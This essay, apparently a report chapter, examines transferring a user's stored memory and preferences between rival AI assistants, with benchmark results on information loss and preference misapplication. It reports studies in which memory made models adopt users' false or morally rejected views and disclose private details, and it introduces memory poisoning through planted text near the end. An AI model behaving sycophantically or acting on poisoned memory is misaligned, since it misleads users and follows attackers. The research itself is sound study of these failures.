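Suppose two rival assistants both adopt Portable Memory, and Maya's bundle arrives with every checksum correct. Both correctly read the record "Prefers aisle seats", which has a confidence of 0.7. She asks both to book the same flight, on which a middle seat is free and an aisle seat costs $40. One assistant treats preferences as tie-breakers and takes the middle seat, while the other treats them as instructions and pays $40 for the aisle seat.

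Engineers distinguish syntactic interoperability, where two systems can read the same fields and values, from semantic interoperability, where they also interpret them the same way. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues compare their proposal to iCalendar, the format that lets calendars exchange appointments, and Gines makes the same comparison. iCalendar works because every calendar program defines a start time the same way. There is no shared definition of "prefers aisle seats" to establish how much the user would pay for one, whether she would take a later flight to get one, or whether the preference applies when she travels with a child.

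The confidence number doesn't settle this either, because 70% could mean a 70% chance that she likes aisle seats or that she chooses them 70% of the time. Ferro requires assistants to consider confidence when they choose which memories to use, and recommends preferring higher values when space is short. These rules help an assistant decide whether to look at the entry, but not whether to spend $40 on an aisle seat.

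Minh's draft separates the encoding of memory, its transport, and the reasoning a model does with it. It standardises only the first two and deliberately leaves out the reasoning. He compares this to the web, where a shared protocol delivers pages and each browser displays them in its own way. The division is practical because companies would never agree on how their models should reason, and they compete partly on how well their models interpret memory. But people can usually see when a browser displays a page badly, while a misread memory can be harder to notice. If Maya's assistant treats her preference for an aisle seat as a requirement and hides every flight without a free one, she doesn't see the cheaper flight she would have taken.

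A more detailed record can narrow down where a mistake occurred. In *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, Ferro and Schrock (2026) propose a signed receipt that shows which memories a program selected for an AI system, in what order and in what words. If an assistant booked a middle seat, the receipt could show whether the aisle preference was in the text prepared for the model. It could not show that the model received the text or gave it any weight, and every receipt must state that it doesn't establish whether the model used the text.

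The companies could agree on what some preferences mean by making them more specific. "Pay up to $15 extra for an aisle seat, and ask above that" leaves much less room for disagreement, since both assistants would interpret the dollar limit the same way. A format could have a field for that amount. This approach would work for prices, dates and yes-or-no rules, but less well for "keep answers short", where two assistants might reasonably choose different lengths.

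Testing behaviour would cover more cases. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) calls for benchmarks that check whether memory can move between agents and systems "while preserving behavior and governance". For Maya's bundle, that would mean giving both assistants the same record and the same $40 choice, then comparing what they book. Someone would also have to ask Maya which booking she wanted, because both assistants could pay a fee she would have refused.

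## How much information a new model loses

If two assistants book different seats from the same record, at least one has probably misjudged Maya, but the bookings don't show how much information was lost or at which step. Goyal and Ray measured both, using invented facts that a program could mark right or wrong.

### One history in four formats

Goyal and Ray generated 48 histories and asked 160 questions about each. Some questions ask for a plain fact. Others depend on a later change, a contradiction, a second name for the same thing, or several facts in combination. The names and values are random codes, so a model can't know the answers from its training and a guess almost never succeeds. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, acted as writers and readers, and the researchers compared four formats:

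- Raw history is the full transcript, which the reader goes through for every question.
- Chunks are passages of about 512 characters. For each question, the system gives the reader the eight passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
- Notes are a summary in ordinary language, up to 128 KiB long, that one of the models writes.
- A fixed-schema graph is a set of short claims, such as "project A, deadline, Friday". The researchers chose the possible relations in advance, and a model fills in the values.

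The list that Maya pastes into a new assistant is most like the notes, and an uploaded archive is like the raw history or the chunks. Only notes and graphs are written by a model, so for those two formats each model answered questions using memory it had written and, separately, memory the other model had written.

| Format | Reader | Score with its own memory | Score with the other model's memory |
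|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Graph | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Graph | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With raw history, Llama scored 71.2% and Qwen 91.1%. With chunks, they scored 53.5% and 56.5%.

### Why the average hides the loss

Retained performance compares a reader's score on inherited memory with its score on memory it wrote itself. When model B takes over from model A, the formula is

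retained performance = (B's score on A's memory − chance) / (B's score on its own memory − chance)

Random guessing would score effectively zero. Qwen scores 0.339 with Llama's notes and 0.472 with its own, so its retained performance is about 0.72. Llama does better with Qwen's notes than with its own, scoring 0.475 compared with 0.376, so its retained performance is about 1.26.

Moving from Llama to Qwen gives 0.72, and moving from Qwen to Llama gives 1.26. The average, 0.99, hides the loss for a person who switches from Llama to Qwen, because that person moves in only one direction. Before the main runs, Goyal and Ray had committed to testing whether notes lose more than five points on average. The result was negative because the two directions cancel out.

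Even that figure is easy to misread, because it compares Llama's notes with notes the user never had, the ones Qwen would have written from the same history. Before the move, Llama answered 37.6% of the questions from its own notes, and afterwards Qwen answered 33.9% from them. When a user moves from Qwen to Llama, the score goes from 47.2% to 47.5%. A user might not notice much change after either move. Most of the loss in moving to Qwen is a missed improvement, since Qwen would have done better if it had taken the notes from the start.

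Both models scored higher with Qwen's notes, so the model that wrote the notes mattered most. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%, although Llama's notes were longer.

The graph scores changed by at most about a tenth of a point when the writer changed. Both models fill in the same fields, which leaves them little freedom to merge or reword facts. However, Goyal and Ray took the schema directly from the event fields in their synthetic histories, so it suited the questions unusually well. A schema for real users would need fields for details such as the medical reason for a rule about flight times and the date the rule ends. The models also read the graph differently from the notes, so the format alone may not explain the graph's high scores.

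### Where the information goes missing

To find where information was lost, Goyal and Ray asked the questions again with better evidence. Giving the reader model the exact stored items that contain the answer removes any search errors. Giving it the original event also removes any errors in how the items were written. The scores below are averaged over the models.

| What the reader receives | Notes | Chunks |
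|---|---|---|
| Whatever the system normally delivers | 41.6% | 55.0% |
| The right stored items | 45.2% | 91.4% |
| The original event | 91.9% | 91.9% |

Readers score 41.6% with notes. A perfect search adds only 3.6 points, and giving readers the original event adds another 46.7, so writing the notes accounts for about 80% of the gap to a perfect score. The last 8.1 points are questions the readers got wrong even with the original event. For chunks, retrieval accounts for 81% of the gap, because the stored passages are intact but the system often picks the wrong ones.

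The loss came from facts missing from the notes, not from each model's difficulty with the other's phrasing. When Qwen rewrote Llama's notes in its own style, accuracy fell by 1.2 points instead of rising.

### What summaries tend to drop

Random codes can't show whether a summary is more likely to lose a preference than a fact. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studies the summaries that coding agents write when their context windows fill up. The agent then continues from the summary alone. In recorded sessions with real users, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

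The same thing happened on a benchmark whose instructions include three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The models tested were much larger than Llama-3.1-8B and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those two scored about the same however often they had to summarise, so the loss of rules did not show in their scores. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can find out what it is building by rereading its files, while the rules exist only in the conversation. Maya's 9 a.m. limit is like those rules, because the assistant could not find it on an airline's website.

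Repeated summarizing makes the loss worse. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) tested three rounds, each of which cut the text to about a sixth of its length and then added a new conversation. It reports that 62.0% of general knowledge survived, but only 36.3% of corrections to the way the assistant worked and 31.5% of facts about particular events. A user who changed assistants several times, each time passing on a summary of the last summary, would put her record through a similar process.

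A model may admit that information is missing. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude summarized 2,000 facts about drugs in about one thirty-seventh of the original length. Asked about 20 of the facts, it answered 8 correctly and said that it no longer had the other 12. This honesty helps only if somebody asks, because an assistant that has lost the 9 a.m. rule has no reason to mention the loss before booking a 7 a.m. flight.

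A summary can also keep the topic and lose the detail that matters. In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "severe peanut allergy" summarized as "dietary preferences", after which the assistant can't tell whether a snack is safe.

*MIGRO* (2026), which describes a memory system, includes a short proof that a better model cannot reliably undo such a loss. Suppose two different histories produce the same summary, but some question has a different correct answer for each. A reader that has only the summary and the question can't tell the histories apart, so it can't guarantee the right answer for both. For example, "No flights before 9 a.m." could come from either Maya's recovery from surgery or a lasting dislike of early mornings. In April, no model could tell from that sentence whether to offer her the 7.40 flight, though a stronger model might make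 a better guess.

### A half-rebuilt search index

Chunks avoid this problem because they keep the original words, but the system finds them by comparing embeddings, so a new embedding model requires new embeddings for every chunk. Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model bge-large-en from version 1.0 to 1.5. Accuracy rose 11.90 points, from 42.6% to 54.5%, when they rebuilt the full index, but only 4.96 points when they made new embeddings for half the chunks.

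Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the database accepted the mixture without reporting an error but ranked the passages less well. Goyal and Ray recommend building the new index separately and switching only when it is complete. They used a deliberately basic search, with no keyword matching or second model to rerank the results, so a better system would probably miss less.

A preference can also become hard to find even without an upgrade. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* gives the example of a one-line instruction, "always target Java 11", that stops appearing in search results after a week of long records about other tasks. To fix this, the paper proposes storing facts and preferences separately from records of events.

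### Repairing inherited memory

Goyal and Ray also tried to repair the memory after a change of model. Their main target was 90% of the score the new model gets with memory it builds itself. Rewriting the notes without the original history missed this target for all 48 histories in both directions. When Llama took over Qwen's notes, the rewriting probably made them worse, because in the main experiment the untouched notes had given Llama about 126% of the score it got with its own memory.

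With the original history, Qwen rebuilt the notes well enough in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of $0.76. Llama succeeded in none because every attempt hit its output limit before finishing, though a higher limit might have helped. The experiment shows that a model can repair the notes from the raw history, but only if it can process that history.

The other formats were easier to repair. New embeddings restored the chunks in all 96 cases across both directions, for about $0.013 each. This only brought accuracy back to the format's usual level. Rebuilding the graph also met the target every time, at almost no cost.

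These results come from two small, outdated models and from histories short enough to fit in their context windows. The questions had exact answers, so they don't test whether a new assistant would understand how much Maya dislikes middle seats. Other experiments have used larger models or different kinds of memory.

### Transfers between other models

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) swapped memories between Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, which come from rival companies. Each model handled requests from simulated bank customers. When it failed, it received the correct steps and saved a rule for similar situations. Later, each model read the other's finished set of rules. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

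| Reader | Success without memory | While building its own rules | With the other model's finished rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% |
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% |

As with Llama and Qwen, both models did best with the rules the stronger model had written. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of inherited rules, because the middle column includes early attempts, when each model had few rules or none. Even so, the weaker model's rules helped the stronger one, because the two had solved different problems.

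Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MemCollab* that lessons written by a stronger model can also make a weaker model perform worse. On four tests of mathematics and coding, Llama-3-8B averaged 41.7% without memory, 45.6% with lessons from its own attempts and 36.3% with lessons from the larger Qwen2.5-32B. They attribute the drop to lessons that mix useful knowledge with the writer's own habits of reasoning. That could account for the difference from the bank experiment, because a bank's rule about a card is the same whichever model reads it, while a strategy that suits a large model may be too hard for a small one to carry out.

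As a remedy, Chang and colleagues have both models attempt the same problem. Another model call compares the better attempt with the worse one and writes down what to do and what to avoid. With these shared lessons, Llama's average rose to 53.9%. Part of the gain comes from comparing attempts, even when they all come from one model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8% with lessons from its own attempts, 67.5% with lessons from comparing several of its own attempts, and 71.6% with lessons from comparing attempts across models. The method needs a known correct answer for each problem. For preferences, that would mean asking Maya which of two bookings she wanted.

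Other results suggest that lessons about how to work transfer less predictably than facts. With one of the two models tested in *XferAgent* (2026), every competing memory method did worse than no memory on a set of general questions. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), a coding agent solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 53.4% with raw logs from other kinds of task and 56.0% with short general lessons. In one case, the agent followed an old log too closely and failed. So a model may work better with short lessons than with raw history, even if raw history is the best thing to store.

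A transfer also loses anything the old model did but never wrote down. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote lessons about controlling a robot, and Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate by reading them. But Astra's low-level habits, which the lessons left out, did not carry over. Similarly, if Maya's old assistant checked with her before every large purchase but never stored a rule to do so, her new one might not check.

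Which model wrote a user's memories may matter little if both models are strong. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Experience to Strategy*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each build a graph of problem-solving strategies, then gave the graphs to two smaller Qwen models. Averaged over seven sets of questions, one Qwen model scored 0.365 with GPT-4o's graph and 0.369 with Gemini's, and the other scored 0.351 and 0.357. The Qwen models didn't build graphs of their own, so we can't calculate retained performance from these figures.

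The smallest losses come from systems that transfer the history itself. The system in *MIGRO* stores every message exactly and uses compact embeddings only to find the relevant ones. When a new model took over this memory, it scored 49.73 on questions about long conversations, against 49.65 when it processed the whole history afresh. For another model, the scores were 45.48 and 45.19. But the system feeds the retrieved text to the new model as embeddings, which a user can't do with a closed assistant such as ChatGPT, so a version for rival products would have to deliver the passages as ordinary text.

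### What a test on preferences would need

None of these experiments measures how much of a person's preferences survives a change of assistant. A suitable test could keep Goyal and Ray's design, in which each model reads both its own memory and the other's. Instead of requesting a stored value, it would have the assistant make a choice, for example between a 7 a.m. and a 10 a.m. flight, once in February and once in April. The histories would need to include reasons, exceptions and end dates, as well as some preferences that users reveal only through their choices. Real users would have to judge the results, because simulated users follow their assigned preferences too consistently.

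The score would also need to use chance as its baseline. Liu and colleagues' tests of preference summaries offered two options, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Suppose a new assistant chooses correctly 75% of the time with its own memory and 65% with an inherited profile. Dividing 65 by 75 gives 0.87, but the share of above-chance performance retained is (65 − 50) / (75 − 50), or 0.60.

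Even that may overstate how much survives, because many users share the same preferences and an assistant can often guess them without a profile. If it would choose correctly 60% of the time with no profile, a profile it wrote itself adds 15 percentage points and an inherited one adds only 5, so a third of the benefit survives. The baseline also matters in the bank experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 using Mistral's rules kept 79% of the success rate it had with its own rules, but only 44% of the improvement those rules had brought.

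The test should also cover more than one part of a user's life. In *MemoryCD* (2026), records of the same people's electronics purchases cut GPT-5's average error on home and kitchen products from 0.43 to 0.30, while records of their books helped little. A profile that looks nearly complete in a test about flights might therefore look nearly empty in one about restaurants. The test should also report results separately for each kind of preference, since forgetting that Maya likes short answers matters less than forgetting a medical limit. A mistake should count as memory loss only if the assistant lacked the information, not if it received the preference and ignored it.

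A user can't run an experiment like this, but a short check may catch a bad transfer. Goyal and Ray found that 20 of their 160 questions predicted the score on the other 140 with an average error of about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to reveal a serious failure but not to confirm that everything transferred. Maya would do better to pick her own questions, starting with the rules whose loss would cause her the most trouble.

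### How much raw history to keep

Keeping the raw history is the best protection against a poor summary, and it takes little storage space. The system in *MIGRO* compresses a million-token history to about 1.9 megabytes without losing any of the saved text. Reading the whole history for every question uses many input tokens, but an assistant can consult it only when needed. Zhu and colleagues link each summary to the original pages and train a small model to detect when the summary isn't enough. On questions about long conversations, accuracy was 75.5% with summaries alone, 87.3% with the original text and 85.1% with this combination, which used 54% fewer input tokens than the original text.

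The assistant still has to recognise when it needs the original, and it has little reason to look for a rule it doesn't know is missing. The small model failed to recognise this need for 28% of the questions where the summary was inadequate and the original would have helped. Salle and colleagues also saved the full conversation in a file that their coding agents could open after each summary, but this didn't improve the agents' results.

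The main drawback of raw history is the privacy risk, since an archive reveals far more than Maya's four entries do. Goyal and Ray advise keeping an encrypted copy of the history, with limited access and a schedule for deleting it. But once that copy is deleted, a third assistant will receive only the second one's notes and will lack anything they left out.

Maya could instead transfer only the passages that support each entry, such as the two booking confirmations behind "Prefers aisle seats". That would reveal much less and let the new assistant correct any entry based on a misinterpretation. But it couldn't restore a preference the old assistant never recorded, because there would be no entry to attach a passage to. This is a serious gap because the notes in these experiments left out so much.

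A reasonable compromise is for Maya to keep the full history where the new company can't read it, at least until the new assistant has handled a few real tasks. If the assistant makes a strange choice, she can search the old chats for the reason and send only the relevant passage. For preferences, she can also state the rule again, with its end date, which was not an option in the experiments with random codes.

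## Whether the receiving agent applies the preferences correctly

Suppose all four of Maya's entries reach her new assistant intact, with their sources and end dates. She then pastes in a twelve-page supplier contract and asks what she should worry about. The assistant must decide whether her entry "Keep answers short" applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives three options for such cases: ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. Here the assistant should ignore it, because Maya meant it only for chat.

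Most early tests looked for the opposite mistake, in which an assistant overlooks a preference that does matter.

### Remembering to use a preference

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called PrefEval. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, chosen so that an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says she dislikes jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Unrelated conversation separates the preference from the request.

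When ten exchanges separated the preference from the question, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. A one-line reminder to consider the user's preferences helped a great deal. On restaurant questions, it raised OpenAI's o1-preview from 50% to 98% after ten exchanges and from 14% to 98% after 300. So o1-preview could find the preference in a very long conversation but often didn't use it without the reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 7% to 45% after ten exchanges but stayed at 2% after 300. All these models have long been superseded.

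The form of the question also matters. When six of the models only had to choose among four options, they picked the suitable one 42% to 74% of the time after about ten exchanges, compared with 25% for guessing. A list of options probably prompts a model to look for a preference in a way that an open request doesn't. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) uses PrefEval in this easier multiple-choice form.

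In PrefEval's main tests, each user has one fixed preference. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, in which preferences change as things happen to the user. It has 20 invented people, more than 180 histories and about 6,000 questions. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) focuses on preferences that users reveal without stating and adds sensitive information.

Low scores on such tests may reflect a failure to retrieve preferences rather than a failure to apply them. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the errors on four memory benchmarks, including PersonaMem. The system answered wrongly after failing to retrieve the evidence it needed in 47% to 66% of all cases, and answered wrongly despite having the evidence in only 6% to 14%. These benchmarks therefore mostly measure retrieval.

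The newest scores come from *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It starts from more than a million likes, skips and other social media reactions, pooled and resampled so that nobody could trace them to a real person. GPT-5.5 used these to create 200 fictional users with posts, chats, messages and calendars. The table compares four ways of giving an assistant each user's record. In one, Mem0 retrieves short facts, and in another, Claude Opus 4.8 searches the files itself.

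| Task | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, its own summary | GPT-5.5, Mem0 | Claude Opus 4.8, file search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use relevant preferences in an answer | 46.6% | 57.7% | 53.7% | 48.9% |
| Stop using an expired preference | 73.1% | 79.7% | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Leave preferences out of a general question | 85.2% | 77.9% | 74.9% | 87.3% |
| Leave a sensitive event out of an answer | 64.2% | 63.1% | 58.4% | 73.1% |
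| All 27 tasks | 53.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 53.7% |

Claude's 53.7% was the best overall score. It understates how well the assistants handle ordinary requests, because the 27 tasks include predicting which post a user will like next, where no system scored above 35.3%. Newer versions have also replaced both models, but they may not remove the trade-off shown in the first and third rows. GPT-5.5 used relevant preferences more often with a summary than with the full history, but it also brought preferences into more questions where they didn't belong.

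### Expired and conflicting entries

Jiang and colleagues tracked 1,554 of their users' interests over 30 days. About 77% kept recurring, 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and the rest were brief bursts. An assistant that never dropped an interest would therefore be right about most of them, which may be why failing to drop old interests is an easy mistake to miss.

When a preference had expired, GPT-5.5 relied on it in 25.7% of answers with its own summary and in 51.4% with Mem0. In typical failures, it treated a finished plan, such as shipping a car or going on a cruise, as current. Mem0 stores a date with each fact, but the date someone planned a cruise doesn't show when their interest ends. Maya's 9 a.m. rule has an explicit end date, which should make it easier to handle, although this experiment didn't test such dates.

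Sometimes the only sign of a change is indirect. In another task, the user had moved to a new city without mentioning it, and the assistant had to recommend something local. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 70% of the time, and the other seven systems succeeded between 47% and 53% of the time. Similarly, Maya might start asking about early trains without ever saying that she has recovered.

Conflicts between entries are easier to settle if their order is clear. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model would follow a preference that contradicted one stated earlier in the conversation. The model followed the later preference more often than it did when the earlier one was unrelated. They suspect that mentioning more preferences draws a model's attention to all of them. But the conversation showed which preference came last, and a pasted list without dates would not.

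Dates can't settle every conflict. Suppose the only flight after 9 a.m. costs $650, while one at 7.40 costs $380. Maya stated the time limit herself, but the $600 ceiling is a guess, so the assistant should rule out the 7.40 flight and ask her whether $650 is acceptable. An assistant that gave both entries equal weight might choose the 7.40 flight because it is cheaper.

### Preferences applied where they don't belong

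Xu and colleagues distinguish topical preferences, such as liking a particular band, from behavioural ones, such as tone and style of reasoning, which they say are often stable across tasks. That stability could lead a model to apply behavioural preferences everywhere. Xiang and colleagues include a case much like Maya's contract, in which a user who likes concise writing asks for a team report with detailed requirements. A model that shortens the report has identified the preference correctly but applied it too broadly.

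*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of error with 1,700 cases. In some, the user's interests are unrelated to the question, as when a keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. In others, the interests only look related. The remaining cases test whether the model gives in to the user's mistaken beliefs or repeats the same preference across answers. Higher scores mean more restraint. Every memory system lowered the average score, by 26% to 61% compared with the same model without memory. On the unrelated questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory and 48.2 with Mem0.

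The comparison is a little unfair, since a model without memory has no personal details to bring in. All the models are also older. Still, the results suggest two causes. The memory systems retrieved entries even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models then gave each word of memory more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention is an imperfect measure of influence, but better retrieval alone would not solve the problem, because some of the misleading entries resembled the question.

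An entry that is true and relevant can also cause harm. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples is a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in facial surgery. On the task that tested for revealing private events, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 36.6% of answers when it had the full history and 6.5% when it used its own summary. GPT-5.5, however, showed slightly less restraint overall with a summary than with the full history. Whether an uploaded archive is riskier than a short list may therefore depend on the assistant.

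### When a profile makes an assistant too agreeable

An entry about Maya is evidence of what she wants, but not of facts about the world. An assistant should consider her preference for aisle seats when it books her a seat, but not when she asks whether aisle seats are safer. Xiang and colleagues tested this distinction by placing a user's familiar but false belief before a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of answers that followed the false belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

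Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared stored memories with ordinary chat history. In simulated conversations, a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or a moral view that most people reject. The model later answered a question on the subject. The researchers counted how often it switched to the user's answer on questions it had answered correctly without any history. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

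| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On science and medicine, the full conversation had no measurable effect and the memories had a small one. The memories had a large effect on moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose similarly with Mem0, from 1.6% to 40.2%. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to what the memory systems saved, often the user's claim without the assistant's objection. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

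Those users were simulated, whereas *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. The researchers gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

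| Model | Rate without context | Estimated change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The two null results show that a profile doesn't make every model more agreeable. Llama 4 Scout became 25 points more agreeable with the students' full conversations, but it also became 15 points more agreeable with artificial conversations that contained nothing about the students. For that model, some of the effect comes from having any long conversation in the context. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user.

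But when two of the models explained political issues, having a user's conversations didn't by itself make the explanations match her views more closely. The match improved only when the model had inferred those views accurately. A more complete transfer could therefore increase this kind of sycophancy, because it gives the new assistant a better picture of what the user believes.

Newer versions have replaced all the models in these two studies, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. *Beyond Similarity* found an effect in the same direction, but GPT 5.1's result is a reason to test each assistant separately.

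*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of entry that such a test should cover: strong beliefs, details tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. For instance, if a profile records that a user is a pharmacist, an assistant may accept a wrong dose from her that it would have questioned from anyone else.

### When two assistants should act differently

Rival assistants differ in their system prompts as well as their models. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the company that the model receives before the user's first message, and its wording can change how the model uses memory. Bensal and colleagues presented the same stored memories to models either as a list of memories or as earlier chat. Models adopted the user's moral view 31.2% of the time with the list and 20.0% of the time with the earlier chat.

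Models also differ in how readily they act. Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants would send a user an unprompted message without good reason. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly stayed silent 89.4% of the time, while GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, did so 42.5% of the time. But Claude also often stayed silent when a message would have been useful. A user who moved from one to the other with an identical profile would notice the change immediately.

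In another experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each used a summary the other had written. Both showed more restraint with GPT-5.5's summary than with Gemini's. The difference is 8.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 9.7 for Gemini in the paper's text, but 4.7 and 1.5 in one of its figures, so only the direction is reliable. So Maya's old assistant can affect how tactful her new one is.

Agents can correctly act on the same preference in different ways. Suppose Maya's profile lists a preference for aisle seats, but her employer's travel agent has a system prompt that forbids paid seat upgrades. The travel agent should book the free middle seat, even if her personal assistant, which is allowed to spend the money, would pay $40 for the aisle. Safety rules can also override a preference. If Maya's profile includes "Don't keep telling me to see a doctor" and she mentions a swollen, painful calf a week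 after surgery, an assistant should still tell her to get medical help at once, because she may have a blood clot.

Defaults differ too, so one assistant's short answer may be three times as long as another's, and neither is wrong unless Maya minds.

A reasonable test is whether the two assistants agree about what Maya wants. If they do, one can still legitimately act differently for a good reason from outside the profile, provided that it tells her. If they disagree, at least one has misread her. Maya can ask each assistant how it interprets an entry, but she also has to watch what it does, since Feng and colleagues found that models often recall a preference and then fail to act on it.

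### Asking the user

An assistant that isn't sure whether an entry applies can ask. Let *q* be the probability that it applies, *A* the cost to the user if the assistant applies it wrongly, and *I* the cost if the assistant wrongly ignores it. The best it can do without asking has an expected cost of

min[(1 − *q*)*A*, *qI*]

The receiving agent should ask the user about a preference when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the nuisance of a question. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Maya, the user, would think an aisle seat worth the $40 fee. If the agent pays the fee when she wouldn't have, she is $30 worse off, because the extra comfort is still worth $10 to her. If it leaves her in a middle seat when she would have paid, she is $20 worse off. The expected loss is 0.3 × $30 = $9 from paying and 0.7 × $20 = $14 from not paying, so paying is the better guess. Asking would avoid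 that $9 loss, so the agent should ask unless Maya would give more than $9 to avoid the interruption.

The weak point is that the assistant has to estimate *q*. A model that applies preferences too widely will overestimate *q* and so won't ask the user. A company can partly correct for this by requiring the assistant to ask before any purchase above a certain amount, whatever its estimate.

The evidence for asking the user is indirect. Hyk and Saisubramanian's system, which learned its rules by asking, did well with real users, and the drop from 42.1% to 6.9% shows how much a user's correction can achieve. PrefEval marks an answer as unhelpful if it contains no relevant recommendations. An assistant that asked a sensible question first would probably fail, so training for a high score may discourage assistants from asking.

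### Testing a new assistant on past choices

Maya could also test the new assistant before she lets it spend money. *MemoryCD* tests models on real Amazon customers' histories by holding back each person's most recent reviews and having the model predict the ratings or rank the products. Similarly, Maya could hold back ten recent flight bookings, show the assistant the flights that were available each time, and see whether it picks the one she booked. She would have to remove those bookings from the uploaded history, or the assistant could look up the answers.

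The test should involve the same kind of decision Maya plans to delegate, because an assistant that can predict how much she would like a flight may still choose badly among five. With a customer's full history, GPT-5, now superseded, predicted book ratings to within a third of a star on average. But when it ranked books for the same customers, it scored only 0.146 out of 1 for its first choice. Summaries raised that score to 0.232 but made the rating predictions slightly worse.

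Tests should also check whether the agent accounts for dates. *DynamicMem* (2026) tests a system's knowledge of a user at five points, three months apart, and gives credit only for the current answer. Maya's bookings from before March show what she chose while recovering, so the assistant's choices should match them only when it is told the date is before March.

Past choices rarely include cases in which a preference should have no effect, so she would have to add some:

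| Request | Correct result | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Review a contract | Lists every serious risk | Applies a chat preference to other work |
| Say whether aisle seats are safer | Gives the answer anyone would get | Treats a preference as evidence |
| Book a flight for a colleague | Asks about the colleague's preferences | Applies Maya's preferences to someone else |
| Ask a hotel for a late check-in | Leaves out her surgery | Reveals a private detail |

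Passing a short test doesn't prove that an assistant is good, although the test can reveal a bad one. If the assistant passes all of 20 independent cases, its failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because an assistant with that failure rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Maya might accept that risk for restaurant suggestions but not for medical limits, so she should have the assistant confirm those limits every time.

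### Adding examples to a rule

When the assistant fails a test, Maya can add that case to the rule as an example: "Keep answers short. For example, give me only the gate number if I ask for my gate, but list every risk if I ask about a contract." The second example matters more because it shows when the rule doesn't apply.

Experiments with worked examples give this idea limited support. In PrefEval, examples of how to reason about a preference worked better than no help, but the one-line reminder usually worked better still. Hu and colleagues tried examples, reminders and a method of condensing memories. These improved restraint by up to 20%, but often made the models worse at recalling facts about the user, by up to 8.5%. Bensal and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they warned a model that memories might be misconceptions. The model adopted the user's moral view less often (26.5%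 of the time, down from 41.0%), but its accuracy on a separate memory test also fell, from 73.6% to 72.6%.

All of these were general instructions that applied to every entry. An example attached to one rule would not change the other entries, so it might avoid some of that downside, but none of these studies tested examples from a user's own life. Maya would need to rerun all the cases after each change, because an assistant that learns to write more about contracts may also start writing more about gates.

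## False and planted entries that travel with a profile

An assistant that applies Maya's profile perfectly will also apply any false entries in it. Her old assistant may have misread something she said. Somebody else may have planted text in a page or document that the assistant read, an attack known as memory poisoning. Or the assistant may have changed what she wants through the options it showed her and the choices it encouraged. In each case, the new assistant receives the conclusion without the evidence that might have exposed the problem.

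### Mistaken inferences

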